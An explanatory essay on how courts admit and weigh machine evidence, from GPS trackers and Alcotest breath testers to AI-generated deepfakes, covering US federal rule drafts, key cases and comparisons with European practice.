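# AI and Sensor Evidence in Court: Admissibility, Reliability and the Burden of Proof

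## How machine evidence reaches a court, and who must prove what

Machine evidence is information produced by a device or computer program and offered in court to prove a fact. It comes from breath testers, speed cameras, vehicle logs and location trackers, and from programs that compare faces or interpret mixtures of DNA. It passes through the same stages as a letter or a fingerprint. The party offering it, the proponent, must show that it is fit for the court to consider. The other party, the opponent, may challenge it. The decision-maker (a jury, a judge or an official) then finds the facts. Because nobody can cross-examine a device, the court has to rely on people and documents for evidence of its accuracy.

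Machine output can be a recording, a measurement or an inference. A recording is a captured scene or message, such as security video. A measurement is a number for a physical quantity, such as speed, breath alcohol or position. An inference is a conclusion that a program computes from data, for example that a face in a video belongs to a certain man.

### A tracker in a stack of banknotes

On 13 May 2011 a man passed a note to a teller at a credit union in Des Moines, Iowa, and left with about $5,900. The teller had hidden a GPS tracker in the money. *United States v. Brooks* (Gruender, 2013), a federal appeals court opinion, traces the tracker's log from the robbery to the verdict.

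The device switches itself on 30 to 40 seconds after someone picks it up, and it began transmitting at 12:15 p.m. A GPS receiver computes its position from its measured distances to several satellites. The credit union's security company stored the positions on its server, and the prosecution later offered the printed tracking reports in court. The signal moved along the street where a neighbour had seen a man run to a white car, and later turned east. At 12:26 it vanished for about five minutes, then came back and stopped two or three miles from the credit union. About twenty minutes after the robbery, police found Robin Brooks in a stolen van, with the tracker inside a hollowed-out bundle of twenties.

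Errors can enter such a log at every step. The US government's page *GPS Accuracy* gives a typical error of up to 4.9 metres for a smartphone under open sky, and more near buildings, bridges and trees, which block or reflect the signal. The government's accuracy commitment covers the signal the satellites broadcast but not the device that receives it. Even a correct position can mislead if the map shows a business in the wrong place.

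Peerali and Booth (2026), in *GPS evidence in collision cases*, report tests of 13 consumer devices. Depending on the device, 95 percent of positions fell within 11 to 24 feet of the true location. One clock was three minutes off. One of nearly 500 files began its track 1.8 miles from the true location and took seven minutes to drift onto the right path. Peerali represents injured plaintiffs and Booth works for the firm that ran the tests, so both benefit when courts use this kind of data, which makes their account of its faults more believable. How much a fault matters depends on the question. An error of 24 feet matters little when the issue is which part of Des Moines a robber fled to, but it can decide a collision case that depends on whether a cyclist was inside a bicycle lane four to six feet wide.

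Recordings raise different problems. Someone may have edited, fabricated or misdated a video, and even a genuine one may show less than it seems to. Two cameras filmed the Des Moines robber in a bright orange hat, but the teller identified the man on the video only as "the robber", never as Brooks. The jurors had to connect him to Brooks themselves, using the clothes police recovered.

If a face recognition program had made the identification, the prosecution would have been offering a machine's inference, which can be wrong even when the picture is genuine and sharp. *Report of the Advisory Committee on Evidence Rules* (Furman, 2026), written by the chair of the body that drafts changes to the US federal rules of evidence, lists the main dangers of AI evidence in a draft note. People may use a program for a job it was not built for, the data behind it may be biased, and sometimes nobody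 can explain how it reached its result.

### Getting in, and counting for something

Evidence is admissible if the decision-maker may consider it at all, and its weight is how much it should influence the decision once admitted.

Brooks objected to admitting the log. The trial judge took judicial notice of GPS technology in general, which means accepting a fact without proof because nobody can reasonably dispute it, but required the prosecution to call a witness about this particular tracker. The witness was an account executive who had worked for the security company for eighteen years, gone through its training and demonstrated the device dozens of times. He explained the missing five minutes by saying that tall buildings or tunnels can block the signal. The appeals court found his testimony sufficient, partly because the route matched what witnesses and police had seen.

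Five years later the Supreme Court of South Carolina considered a much weaker showing. Two masked men had robbed a restaurant, and one suspect, Christopher Wilson, had been wearing a GPS ankle monitor. At the trial of the other, Donte Brown, a probation agent said of Wilson's GPS log, "It is very accurate. We use it in court all the time." In *State v. Brown*, Kittredge (2018) held for the court that this testimony proved nothing about accuracy. The court did not question GPS technology in general, but it wanted some evidence about the system that had produced these records, which had unexplained gaps and inconsistent serial numbers.

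The court still upheld Brown's convictions because it concluded that the wrongly admitted log had not contributed to the verdict. His DNA profile was consistent with a mixture on the gun, two girlfriends and a cellmate testified against him, and phone records supported the girlfriends. The Brooks court, reviewing whether the evidence was sufficient, likewise observed that the tracker tied Brooks to the robbery even without its reports, since police had found it beside him. An Ohio appeals court also considered location data alongside other evidence in *State v. McGrath* (2025), a case of insurance fraud and attempted theft. According to Court News Ohio, the court relied on GPS data that placed McGrath where the car was later recovered, an hour before he reported it stolen, together with police body-camera footage and his own contradictory statements.

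Two numbers help to express the weight of evidence. The false positive rate is how often a method reports a match or an event when there is none. Suppose volunteers wear ankle monitors for 1,000 nights, staying well away from a certain shop, and the software reports "at the shop" on five of those nights. The false positive rate is 5 in 1,000, or 0.5 percent. At that rate, the software would wrongly place about ten of 2,000 wearers at the shop on a night when all of them were elsewhere.

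The likelihood ratio is how many times more probable the evidence is if one account is true than if the other is. The expert in Brown's case testified that about 97.8 percent of the population could be excluded as contributors to the DNA on the gun handle, but Brown could not. A person who never touched the gun would therefore fit by coincidence about 2.2 percent of the time. If everyone who handled it were certain to fit, the ratio would be 1 divided by 0.022, or about 45. If a true handler fitted only 80 percent of the time, the ratio would be about 36. The probability that Brown handled the gun also depends on the other evidence, so a ratio of 45 does not mean he is 45 times more likely to have handled it than not.

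### Burdens, presumptions and standards

A party with the legal burden (in the US, the burden of persuasion) must prove a fact to the required standard or lose on it. In a criminal trial, the prosecution carries this burden on nearly every element of the offence. The lighter evidential burden (in the US, the burden of production) requires a party only to produce enough evidence to make a fact a live issue. Under English law, a defendant who pleads self-defence must point to some evidence of it, and the prosecution must then disprove it.

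The two burdens can fall on opposing parties in the same dispute over machine evidence. Furman's committee is holding in reserve a working draft on deepfakes, recordings fabricated by AI, in case the courts need it. Under the draft, an opponent who alleges fabrication must first produce evidence from which a reasonable person could find it. Only then would the proponent have to persuade the judge that the item is more likely than not authentic. A bare allegation would not be enough, much as it was not enough for Brooks to assert that GPS was "relatively new".

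Under a presumption, a court takes a fact as true until the other side produces evidence against it. Under section 1552 of California's Evidence Code, a court presumes that a printout accurately represents the data in the computer. If the opponent brings evidence that it does not, the proponent must prove that it does. Peerali and Booth warn that the presumption does not show that the device was working properly or that the data were right to begin with.

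The standard of proof is how sure the decision-maker must be. Most civil cases in the US and England require proof that a fact is more likely than not to be true, which US lawyers call a preponderance of the evidence and English lawyers the balance of probabilities. US law also has an intermediate standard, "clear and convincing evidence", for certain issues. A criminal conviction requires proof beyond reasonable doubt, and English judges usually tell jurors that they must be sure. Courts avoid expressing the criminal standard as a percentage. German civil courts require more than the balance of probabilities, and the judge must reach a practical certainty that silences doubt without excluding it entirely.

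The facts behind the U.S. Supreme Court's *United States v. Watts* (1997) show how far apart two standards can lie. A jury convicted a defendant named Putra over a cocaine deal on 8 May 1992 and acquitted her over another on 9 May. The sentencing judge then found it more likely than not that she had been involved on 9 May as well, and counted both quantities. The Supreme Court allowed this, since an acquittal establishes only that the jury had a reasonable doubt. (The US Sentencing Commission changed its guidelines in 2024 to keep most acquitted conduct out of the calculation.)

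### Two tests for preliminary facts

Before a jury hears a piece of evidence, a US judge often has to decide some facts about it, called preliminary facts. Rule 104 of the Federal Rules of Evidence sets two tests for them.

Under Rule 104(a), the judge rather than the jury decides whether the preliminary fact is true. The Supreme Court held in *Bourjaily v. United States* (1987) that the standard is more likely than not. The judge may consider material that the rules of evidence would keep from the jury, except privileged communications. Brooks, for instance, objected that the tracking reports were hearsay, and the answer depended on whether the security company routinely kept such data, which was for the judge to decide.

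Rule 104(b) covers evidence whose relevance depends on some further fact, known as conditional relevance. *My Old Friend, "Conditional Relevance," May Not Be Dead* (Berman, 2026) quotes an example from the official note of 1972, that a spoken statement cannot prove somebody had notice of something unless that person heard it. Wilson's ankle monitor is another example, because his movements count against Brown only if Brown was with him. Under *Huddleston v. United States* (1988), the judge decides only whether a jury could reasonably find the further fact more likely than not. The prosecution in that case wanted to show that the defendant had earlier sold stolen televisions. Chief Justice Rehnquist held that jurors could reasonably infer that the televisions were stolen from the low price, the large quantity, the missing bill of sale and the defendant's part in other sales of stolen goods.

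Suppose a judge puts the chance that Brown was with Wilson at 40 percent. She would exclude the log if Rule 104(a) applied, but under Rule 104(b) she must let the jury have it if sensible jurors could put the chance above 50 percent. The committee's reason for the lower test is that jurors can judge such questions as well as she can and run little risk of being misled. The difference has a large practical effect on machine evidence because the lower test governs whether an item is genuine (Rule 901), while the higher one governs whether an expert's method is reliable (Rule 702).

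The Judicial Conference of the United States' *Preliminary Draft of Proposed Amendments to the Federal Rules* (2026), published in August, would add the *Bourjaily* standard to the text of Rule 104(a). Courts have sometimes treated doubts about admissibility as questions of weight and left them to the jury, which the committee attributes partly to the rule's not stating the standard.

The draft would abolish conditional relevance as a separate category in Rule 104(b). The proponent of any evidence would have to show that the decision-maker could reasonably find it relevant, and the judge could draw on common knowledge in deciding so. The committee adopts the evidence scholar Ronald Allen's 1992 argument that all evidence depends on some intermediate premise, so "conditional" evidence is not a distinct kind. A gun found on a robbery suspect needs no further proof of relevance. Jurors in a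 farming state may already know whether fertilizer on the premises bears on an explosion, while jurors in a city may need evidence. A judge could presumably rely on common knowledge for a phone's location history, but much less for the output of a DNA program.

The lower threshold would not change, since the committee equates "could reasonably find" with the old phrase "sufficient to support a finding", which Rule 901 would keep. State courts have their own rules, and Berman points out that Maryland's rules still include conditional relevance.

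The advisory committee unanimously approved the draft for publication, but it is not yet law. The public may comment until 15 February 2027, and the first hearing on the evidence rules is due on 11 January if anyone asks to testify. The draft then needs approval from the advisory committee, the standing committee above it, the Judicial Conference and the Supreme Court. Unless Congress intervenes, it could take effect on 1 December 2028 at the earliest.

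### Screening evidence or weighing it freely

These preliminary rulings exist largely because lay jurors decide the case and give no reasons. English criminal trials also use juries, and the judge may exclude prosecution evidence that would make the trial unfair. English civil judges, who nearly always sit without a jury, admit far more evidence and then consider how much weight to give it.

Courts in continental Europe usually admit evidence and consider doubts about its accuracy when deciding how much weight to give it, even in criminal cases. Section 261 of the German Code of Criminal Procedure requires the court to decide by its free conviction, drawn from the whole hearing. Article 427 of the French code allows an offence to be proved by any means, unless a statute provides otherwise, and leaves the judge to decide by *intime conviction*, or inner conviction. Both rules replaced an older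 system of "legal proof", in which the law fixed the weight of evidence, so that a conviction for a serious crime might require a confession or two eyewitnesses. Continental courts do exclude some evidence, but chiefly because of how the authorities obtained it.

A German court would therefore probably not have held a separate hearing on whether to admit the Des Moines tracker evidence. German criminal judges have a duty to investigate the facts themselves, so they could have questioned the security company or appointed an expert. They would then have had to explain in a written judgment why they relied on the tracker despite the five-minute gap, and a higher court could have set the verdict aside if that explanation was incomplete or contradictory. The drawback is that judges who have seen unreliable evidence must try to disregard it, whereas a jury may never see it. But when a jury does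 see such evidence, as in Brown's trial, it gives no reasons for its verdict, so the appeal judges must work out for themselves whether the evidence made a difference.

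## Showing that a recording or data file is genuine

The proponent of a video, a message or a vehicle log must authenticate it, which means showing that it is what the proponent says it is. Under Rule 901(a) of the Federal Rules of Evidence, the proponent has to meet only the lower of the two tests for preliminary facts, by offering enough evidence for reasonable jurors to find the item genuine. After a judge admits a threatening voicemail, for example, the opponent can still argue to the jury that it is a hoax.

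The evidence needed to authenticate an item depends on what the proponent claims it is. A prosecutor who offers a clip as footage of a stabbing needs evidence that the camera recorded the stabbing. If she offers the same clip only as something the defendant posted online, she needs evidence that he posted it.

### Witnesses, details and certificates

Rule 901(b) lists ways of meeting the test. The simplest, in 901(b)(1), is testimony from a witness with knowledge, such as the person who shot the video or someone who was there and recognises the scene. Under 901(b)(4), the proponent relies on the item's distinctive characteristics. An email, for example, might use a nickname that only one person uses, mention a meeting that only two people attended, and answer an earlier message.

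Neither route suits a camera that nobody was watching, but Rule 901(b)(9) allows evidence that describes a process or system and shows that it "produces an accurate result". A shop manager could explain that the camera records all night and stamps each frame with the time, that she checked its clock, and that she copied the clip herself.

Under Rule 902, some items need no witness to show they are genuine. Since 2017 these have included records generated by an electronic process (902(13)) and data copied from a device or file (902(14)). A qualified person signs a certificate covering what a witness would have said in court, and the proponent gives the opponent notice and a chance to inspect it. Indian law goes further and generally requires a certificate for copies of electronic records. The Rule 902 certificate deals only with genuineness. As Furman points out, under the official note to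 902(13) the opponent can still object that the information is unreliable.

### Hash values and chain of custody

A certificate under 902(14) usually relies on a hash value, a string of characters that a program calculates from the entire contents of a file. The common SHA-256 method always gives 64 characters. The SHA-256 hash of "The quick brown fox jumps over the lazy dog" begins d7a8fbb3. Adding a full stop changes those characters to ef537f25, and nearly all the others change too.

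Suppose a police technician copies a suspect's phone and records the copy's hash value. Two years later, a defence expert calculates the hash value of the file the prosecution is offering. If the two values match, the file is identical to the technician's copy. Changing even one digit of a timestamp would produce a different value. The chance that two different files match by accident is about 1 in 10 to the power of 77. However, researchers have deliberately built pairs of files that share a value under the older MD5 and SHA-1 methods, so a careful examiner uses a newer method.

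A mismatch between a file's hash values does not show what changed, and the cause may be innocent, since a messaging app changes a video's hash when it compresses the video. A match shows only that the file has not changed since it was first hashed, so a video fabricated before then will still match if nobody alters it afterwards.

For the earlier period the court needs a chain of custody, a record of who held the item, when, and what they did with it. Judges usually treat a gap in the chain as affecting the weight of the evidence rather than as a reason to exclude it, unless the gap is so large that no reasonable juror could be confident that the item is the right one.

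### Why 901(b)(9) is an odd fit

A tracker's report may not have come from that tracker, or it may have come from the tracker and be wrong. Most of the examples in Rule 901(b) deal only with the first problem. Rule 901(b)(9) also covers the second, which is a question of reliability, because it requires an "accurate result". But the low test of 901(a) still applies, whereas a judge must find an expert's method reliable on the balance of probabilities. A court that follows the wording can therefore exclude a genuine record because nobody proved the machine accurate, or admit a record on weak evidence of accuracy.

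The evidence scholar Edward Imwinkelried has called for repealing the provision. The rules committee conceded that it is "an odd fit" but hesitated to remove it, partly because parties offering evidence may need it for simple machines such as scales and blood pressure monitors.

*On the Potential Abrogation of Federal Rule of Evidence 901(b)(9)*, an essay in the Texas Law Review, examined how much courts use the provision. A search of two legal databases for federal opinions from 1 January 2020 to 1 April 2026 found only nineteen cases, twelve civil and seven criminal. None involved a scale or a blood pressure monitor. Six concerned documents that people had compiled from electronic data, such as summaries of a vehicle's GPS positions. Another six concerned raw data or communications, including emails and the contents of phones, and four concerned images of a screen. The others included an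 electronically signed arbitration agreement and one witness's use of an Apple AirTag.

The proponent relied on 901(b)(9) in only two of the nineteen opinions. More often, the judge brought it up or the opponent complained that the proponent should have used it. In ten of the other seventeen, the court still found the evidence admissible or potentially admissible. Thirteen opinions mentioned a witness with knowledge as another way to authenticate the evidence. Repeal might therefore change little in practice. But a count of written opinions is a poor test of the committee's worry about simple machines, because judges generally don't write opinions about undisputed readings from devices like a bathroom scale.

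The essay makes a stronger case that courts confuse authenticity with accuracy, because the confusion appears in the judges' own reasoning. In *United States v. Gafford* (2025), heard by the same appeals court that had decided Brooks's case, a witness had used an AirTag to trace missing mail without knowing how the device worked internally. The objection was that nobody had authenticated the tracking information, but the court considered whether her testimony had shown that the AirTag was accurate. It allowed the evidence without an expert, accepting her experience as an ordinary user. In *Magee v. Noe* (2023), a federal trial court in Mississippi refused to treat data on a UPS truck's movements as self-authenticating, because the certificates did not address the accuracy of the process.

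The essay nevertheless recommends keeping 901(b)(9) for now. Draft Rule 707, a separate proposal, would set a reliability test for conclusions reached by AI, but it would not cover ordinary phone or vehicle data that a lay witness presents. For such data, 901(b)(9) may be the only check on accuracy, even if that check belongs in a different rule.

### When the recording itself is a fabrication

All these routes rely on someone who knows the voice, the face or the room to vouch for the recording, and a deepfake can fool that person.

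In *Mendones v. Cushman & Wakefield* (2025), a housing dispute in California, the plaintiffs submitted videos of a supposed witness. Judge Victoria Kolakowski compared them with a genuine recording of the same woman. The woman in the suspect videos spoke in a monotone, did not pause where a speaker normally would, and moved her mouth out of time with the words. According to the file data, an iPhone 6 had recorded one video, but the plaintiffs' account required features that first appeared in the iPhone 15. Another exhibit showed a man in colour against a black-and-white doorbell-camera picture. The judge dismissed the case as a sanction.

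She also suspected other exhibits, but wrote that the court lacked the time, money and expertise to examine them. Daniel Capra, a law professor and the reporter (chief drafter) to the Advisory Committee on Evidence Rules (2026), calls the Mendones video "one of the worst deepfakes ever". The video is good evidence that litigants will submit deepfakes, but because it was so poorly made, it is weak evidence that judges will notice better ones.

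In a Texas case, prosecutors indicted an innocent person based on false audio and video that an informant had given the US government. They later had the case dismissed without giving a reason on the docket. The facts came out in open court in January 2026, when a judge sentenced the informant for obstruction of justice. Brinsa (2026) cautions in *Proof Is Becoming a Subscription* that nobody has established that AI produced the material.

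### The two steps of draft Rule 901(c)

Under the committee's draft on deepfakes, the opponent's evidence of fabrication must meet the same low standard that Rule 901(a) sets for the proponent. If the opponent meets that standard, the proponent must persuade the judge that the item is more likely than not authentic.

Suppose a dismissed employee offers a phone recording in which his manager admits to firing him for his age. A colleague recognises the manager's voice. The manager swears that she never made the call, and her phone company's records show no call that day. Reasonable people could find that the recording was fabricated, so the second step begins. The colleague's evidence would not normally be enough at this step, since a cloned voice would fool the colleague too. The employee would do better to hand over his phone so that an examiner could look for traces of the call. If the judge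 puts the chance that the recording is genuine at 45 percent, she must exclude it. Under the present rule, the colleague's evidence would normally be enough to get the recording to the jury.

In *Burnley v. Valentin* (2026), a case in a federal court in Virginia, the defendant said that a recorded phone call was a deepfake. After a hearing, the court accepted the recording because a witness who knew his voice had identified it. Capra thinks the draft would change that result.

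The draft would also apply to items that normally authenticate themselves under Rule 902, such as newspapers, and would usually require the opponent to give notice before trial. An opponent who loses before the judge could still argue to the jury that the item is fake. But the draft covers only generative AI, so the higher standard would not have applied to the Texas informant's recordings if he used ordinary editing software.

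Committee members and officials disagree about how hard the first step would be. Elizabeth Shapiro of the Department of Justice asked how anyone could produce evidence of fabrication if the best deepfakes are undetectable. Capra answered that surrounding evidence, such as the source device or the files stored around the recording, can reveal a fake. Furman had the opposite concern, that a defendant might pass the first step simply by swearing that he is not the man in the video. Capra replied that a judge would still have to find such evidence sufficient. The draft does not settle whether a sworn denial is enough. If it is, anyone willing to swear one can make the proponent meet the higher standard. If it is not, the draft may do little for the victim of a good fake, who may have no other evidence.

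New York's highest court has been stricter with proponents. In *Matter of M.S.* (February 2026), a family court case, one side offered videos that appeared to show an adult sexually abusing a child. The court held by four votes to three that nobody had properly authenticated them. The match between the furniture in the videos and the real room was not enough, because most fabricated videos build on real details and a person who had held the videos was technically skilled. Judge Singas, dissenting, objected that there was no evidence of fabrication. She cited the federal draft as the more sensible approach because it would have required such evidence before the proponent had to respond.

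### The liar's dividend

Singas's objection raises the reverse danger, that a dishonest person can dismiss a genuine recording as fake because people know that deepfakes exist. The legal scholars Bobby Chesney and Danielle Citron coined the term "liar's dividend" for the advantage this gives the liar.

US judges already have some ways to limit unsupported claims that evidence is fake. Under Rule 403 they may exclude evidence if the risk of confusing or misleading the jury substantially outweighs its value. In *United States v. Peterson* (2019), a federal appeals court relied on that rule to uphold a trial judge's refusal to let the defence demonstrate how easily anyone can fake a text message. Nothing connected the demonstration to the messages in the case. Judges also control what lawyers may say. In *Lee v. City of Troy* (2021), defence counsel told the jury, without any basis, that the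 plaintiff's videos were "manufactured", and the judge set aside the defence verdict.

These controls work only if judges use them. In *State v. Amyda* (2026), an Iowa sexual abuse prosecution, the defendant argued throughout the trial that a video of the abuse might be a deepfake, although he had no evidence for this. The appeals court called the argument speculation and upheld the admission of the video. But it treated possible fakery as a question of how much weight the jury should give the video, so future defendants could still make the same argument to juries.

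Guidance for Canadian judges is similar. *What the Canadian Judicial Council Says About AI and Deepfake Evidence* (Lee, 2026) summarises guidance that judges should decide a claim of fakery on the rest of the evidence, without accepting it merely because the technology exists or simply dismissing it. In *R. v. Medow* (2025), an Ontario court accepted that deepfakes are improving but rejected an unsupported claim that somebody had manipulated police body-camera footage.

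### Detectors, watermarks and the phone itself

Software does not appear able to settle these disputes. NewsGuard, which rates the reliability of news sources, took 20 videos made with OpenAI's video generator Sora, removed their visible watermarks with a free tool, and asked three chatbots whether AI had made them. The committee's papers reprint the results.

| Chatbot | Missed, watermark removed | Missed, watermark present |
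|---|---|---|
| Grok (xAI) | 95% | 30% |
| ChatGPT (OpenAI) | 92.5% | 7.5% |
| Gemini (Google) | 78% | 0% |

A clean result is weak evidence that a video is genuine. Even if Gemini never mistook a genuine video for a fake, it would still pass 78 percent of the unmarked fakes, so a pass would be only about 1.3 times (1 divided by 0.78) as probable for a genuine video as for an unmarked fake. For Grok, this likelihood ratio is about 1.05, so a pass is almost no evidence. A Sora watermark is strong evidence that a video is artificial, but a missing one proves very little because free tools can remove it.

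Chatbots are not specialised detectors, and the test was small. But purpose-built detectors have a similar weakness, according to a February 2026 *Forbes* article by the digital forensic examiner Lars Daniel, which Capra quotes. They do well on laboratory samples, but their accuracy falls sharply on new kinds of fakes or on files that a social media site has compressed. Another article in Capra's collection criticises detectors that give a figure such as "86% likely" without considering whether compression or odd lighting explains it.

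Another approach is to mark genuine recordings. Under the C2PA standard, which several large technology companies and camera makers support, a camera attaches a cryptographic record of the device, the time and any later edits. Daniel thinks the idea is right but notes that the vast majority of photographs offered as evidence today carry no such record.

Daniel, who examines devices for a living, prefers to check the phone or computer that supposedly made the file. A genuine photograph is stored among thousands of others, with consistent names, times and system records. A screenshot of a threatening message is probably fabricated if the message database, notifications and backups contain no matching entry. Daniel admits that someone can photograph an AI image on a monitor, which creates a new file with a real camera's data. The method also costs money and cannot be used when the original device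 is gone.

### Whether to act now

In January 2026 the Federal Judicial Center, the research agency of the federal courts, surveyed federal trial judges, and the Advisory Committee on Evidence Rules received the results that spring. Of the judges invited, 931 (45 percent) replied. Fifteen had seen a recording or photograph challenged as a deepfake, and ten of those fifteen had seen it only once in two years. Even that count may be too high, since one of the few cases the researchers could trace involved only a zoomed-in clip.

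Among judges who had never faced the issue, 82 percent said they would require the challenger to make some showing before they looked further. Of their comments on what that showing should be, 42 percent mentioned minimal evidence, such as an affidavit, and 35 percent would accept a reasoned argument, which is less than the draft requires. Fifty-five percent of these judges wanted the rules amended. Among the fifteen judges who had dealt with such claims, five did, though that group is too small to support a firm conclusion.

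The case for waiting rests partly on these numbers. Courts have long dealt with forgeries, and offering a fake in evidence is a crime. Shapiro warned that a special rule could encourage deepfake claims, delay trials and force the government to hire experts routinely. The evidence scholar Edward Cheng argues that if fakes become common, jurors will stop trusting recordings for their own sake and judge them by the person who presents them, much as they do other testimony. He adds that no special rule protects jurors from their overconfidence in eyewitnesses.

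Capra replies that jurors could be fooled for a long time before they adjust. The survey also counted challenges, so it would have missed any fake that nobody challenged. Erica Yew, a California judge, told NBC News she believes fabricated evidence is much more common than public reports suggest. New rules also take years to adopt. If the committee had published its draft in the summer of 2026, the rule could not have taken effect before 1 December 2028.

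The strongest reason for changing the standard, though, is that under the present rule judges cannot easily exclude a recording they think is probably fake when a sincere witness vouches for it. Judges can already demand some basis for a claim of fakery, as the Iowa court did, but only a change in the standard would let them keep out such a recording. This problem has little to do with how many fakes there are, and Cheng's argument does not really address it.

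The committee declined to publish the draft in 2025, according to UIC Law Library's *A Deepfake Evidentiary Rule (Just in Case)*. In May 2026 it postponed the question again, until a small conference of AI specialists and trial lawyers at its autumn meeting. Lexvisio's *Federal Rules Committee Still Reviewing AI Expert Witnesses* (2026) gives the date as 15 October. According to *Suggested Topics and Questions for Consideration by the Advisory Committee*, a letter from LCJ, a civil litigation lobby, the conference was meant to decide whether drafts 707 and 901(c) are necessary and, if so, how to make them workable.

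A day after the scheduled date, IBTimes UK's *OpenAI Warns Courts May Have No Reliable Way to Spot AI Deepfake* (2026) reported warnings from OpenAI and Meta that deepfakes could cause difficulty for the courts. The warnings are hard to dismiss because both companies build the generators, but the rule-makers do not seem to be moving any faster. Law360's *Judiciary Stuck In AI Rulemaking Rut As Attys, Judges Protest* describes officials as "inching toward mothballing" the AI project, amid worries about the burden on litigators and how to define AI. If the committee approved draft Rule 901(c) for comment in 2027, the rule would take effect in December 2029 at the earliest on the usual timetable.

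## Measurements from breath testers, speed cameras and other sensors

A breath-test printout can be genuine and still show the wrong number. Small errors matter because many traffic laws impose a penalty at an exact threshold. In New Jersey, a driver with a blood alcohol concentration of 0.08 percent is guilty of driving while intoxicated, however well he was driving.

### From a breath to a number

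In *State v. Jane H. Chun, et al* (2008), Justice Hoens of the Supreme Court of New Jersey described how the Alcotest 7110 measures alcohol in a driver's breath. A police officer first watches the driver for twenty minutes so that any alcohol left in the mouth can clear. The machine samples the air in the room, then tests itself on vapour from a solution of known strength, 0.10 percent, and stops unless the result lies between 0.095 and 0.105. The driver then blows into it twice, at least two minutes apart.

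Two sensors test each breath. One measures how much infrared light the alcohol absorbs, and the other is a fuel cell that produces an electric current when alcohol reacts in it. Neither measures blood alcohol directly, so the software estimates it by assuming that blood holds 2,100 times as much alcohol as the same volume of breath. If a driver's own ratio were 1,900, a true blood level of 0.075 would be reported as about 0.083. The court accepted the assumption because it makes the result too low for the vast majority of people, though it conceded that the result may be too high for a few.

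The printout lists all four readings to three decimal places. The official result is the lowest reading, truncated to two places, so 0.089 becomes 0.08. The machine also stores the test data, which State Police coordinators copy to disc.

A laser speed camera goes through similar stages. Backes and Eichler, in a German legal reference work, describe a device that sweeps the road with short light pulses, covering several lanes up to 70 metres away. The time a pulse takes to return gives the distance to the car. If the car is 30 metres away and half a second later is 23 metres away, it is approaching at 14 metres per second, or about 50 km/h.

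### Where errors enter

Sensors change with age. The Alcotest's fuel cell gradually reads too low, and the software compensates by raising the fuel cell's result. The defendants in *Chun* objected to this, but the court found the adjustment minor and ordered the State to recalibrate the devices every six months instead of every year. It also noted that the adjustment weakened the claim by the manufacturer, Draeger, that the device's two sensors were "completely independent".

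Some people and conditions fall outside what the designers planned for. The machine required at least 1.5 litres of breath, which some women over sixty cannot supply, and police could charge drivers who fell short with refusing the test. The court lowered the minimum for those women to 1.2 litres. The special master, a retired judge the court had appointed to hear the evidence, also wanted a sensor for breath temperature, since warmer breath might carry more alcohol. The court declined to require one because it saw little evidence of a real effect.

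Sensor evidence can also depend on whether the time was recorded correctly. The Alcotest blocks a test until twenty minutes after the arrest, but it counts from the arrest time the operator types in. On a road with electronic signs, the speed limit can change during the day, so a camera with a wrong clock could lead an official to apply the wrong limit. In a case before the Verfassungsgerichtshof Rheinland-Pfalz (2022), a German state constitutional court, the defence had asked the police to account for the time set on the camera.

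Software faults can go unnoticed in rarely used parts of a program. When the results of the first two breaths differed too much, the Alcotest required a third, and a programming error could then make the final figure wrong. The individual readings were still correct, so the court ordered the State to recalculate the result in every case with three breaths. The program's catastrophic error detection was also switched off, and the court required the State to restore it.

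Operators make mistakes too. If the driver swallows something or brings up stomach contents during the twenty-minute observation period, the officer has to restart it, but no sensor checks that the officer was watching.

### Approval in advance

Proving all this for every driver would take an expert and several days, so legal systems settle most of it beforehand. An authority or a high court approves a type of device. Technicians then calibrate each machine at fixed intervals by checking its readings against known values and adjusting it, and operators follow a prescribed procedure. If the proponent proves that these steps were followed, the court accepts the reading as correct unless the opponent gives it a reason for doubt. Unlike the general presumption that a computer was working, this presumption depends on someone having tested the model first. Evidence from many other sensors, such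 as the microphones that police use to detect gunshots, is presented in court without comparable approval.

In New Jersey, the State Supreme Court approved the Alcotest after twenty drivers from one county challenged it. A special master heard four months of testimony, then ten more days after experts had examined the program's source code. The court found the device reliable but, among other conditions, narrowed the permitted spread between a driver's readings from 10 percent either side of their average to 5 percent. It also barred the use of earlier results outside the narrower range as proof of the offence.

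Since then, New Jersey prosecutors have not had to prove the science again. They must show by clear and convincing evidence that the machine was in working order, that the operator was qualified, and that the operator gave the test correctly. As proof that the machine was working, the court requires the latest calibration report, a report on the current test solution, and a certificate of that solution's strength.

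Drivers challenged the Alcotest again in 2013, arguing that the State had not revised the software or built a searchable database of results as the court had ordered. According to Insurance Journal's *New Jersey High Court Upholds Reliability of Alcotest* (2013), the court again found the test reliable and the database adequate.

### One missing thermometer

The reliability of a calibration report depends on the person who signs it. In 2016, prosecutors indicted Marc Dennis, a State Police coordinator who calibrated Alcotests in five counties, alleging that he had skipped a step on three machines and falsely certified that he had done it. Since his other certificates could not be relied on either, the State counted every driver tested on a machine he had calibrated, 20,667 in total.

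The step in question was a temperature check. A coordinator calibrates the Alcotest with vapour from solutions heated to 34 degrees Celsius to imitate breath. If a solution is too cool, it gives off less alcohol, and the coordinator would unknowingly set the machine to read too high. The coordinator therefore had to check each solution with a separate thermometer whose accuracy was traceable, through a documented chain of comparisons, to the standards of the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST).

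In *State v. Eileen Cassidy* (2018), the State asked the Supreme Court of New Jersey to rule that omitting the thermometer did not matter. It argued that Draeger's own two temperature probes made the thermometer redundant, and that ten things would have to go wrong at once before a result was affected. No other state using the Alcotest required the thermometer. The court rejected these arguments, largely because of evidence from the State's own witness, Thomas Brettell, who had designed the procedure. He had added the thermometer in case Draeger's laboratory made an error that affected everything it supplied.

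Andreas Stolz, the defence expert, testified that an undetected difference of one degree would shift readings by seven percent. The opinion gives the example of a driver at 0.075 whom the machine reports at 0.082. A seven percent increase would actually give 0.080, which is still enough to convict.

Most of the Alcotest's safeguards would not help this driver. Both sensors and both breaths depend on the same calibration, so all four readings would be too high. The self-test before each breath test should catch the error, because a solution of 0.10 would read about 0.107 and the machine would stop. But if Draeger had set both its heating units and its probes by a faulty standard, the test solution could also be too cool, and the machine would pass the self-test.

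Nobody established that this had happened or that any driver's result was wrong. The prosecution lost because it had the burden of proving reliability and could not say how much the missing step increased the uncertainty. Stolz explained that every temperature measurement is uncertain, and that a measurement becomes scientifically unreliable when nobody knows how uncertain it is.

The court ruled that all results from machines calibrated without the thermometer were inadmissible. It ordered the State to notify the drivers. Because the State had already waited about a year to do so, the court also relaxed the five-year limit on reopening their cases. It vacated the conviction of Eileen Cassidy, who had pleaded guilty based only on her reading and had since died.

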